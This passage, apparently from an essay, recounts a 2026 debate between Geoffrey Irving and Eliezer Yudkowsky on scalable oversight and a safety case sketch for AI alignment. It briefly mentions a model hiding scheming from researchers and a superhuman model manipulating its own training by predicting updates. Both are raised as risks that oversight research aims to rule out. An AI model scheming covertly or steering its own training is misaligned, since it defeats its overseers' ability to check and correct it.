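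### Yudkowsky and Irving on how hard the problem is

In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about scalable oversight for 90 minutes at a conference called ILIAD III. Irving helped invent AI debate and write the safety case sketch, and Yudkowsky is a writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI. In November, gustaf (2026) published the text as *Transcript*.

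Yudkowsky and Irving began by naming beliefs they expected each other to reject, and raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors." Irving signaled strong disagreement.

Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a theorem about debate can't refute it. Even with a sound protocol, a company has to train the models well, keep checking them in use, and recognize which tasks are too dangerous for a system that makes occasional errors. Misjudging the danger of even one task could cause a disaster.

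The best reason for optimism in the sketch Irving co-wrote is that it replaces a vague problem with a more definite one. To rule out scheming directly, researchers would have to define it and recognize it in a model that may be hiding it. If they can mostly trust the reward, they only have to show that the model isn't passing up much of it. They could study this as an ordinary training question and measure their progress.

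But the sketch addresses only some of Yudkowsky's doubts. It assumes that the model isn't extremely superhuman, partly so that the model can't manipulate its own training by predicting how each update will change it. It also assumes that a few errors are tolerable, though the team has ideas for extending the argument to settings where they aren't. Until someone extends it, a reader could accept every step of the sketch and still agree with Yudkowsky about far more capable systems.
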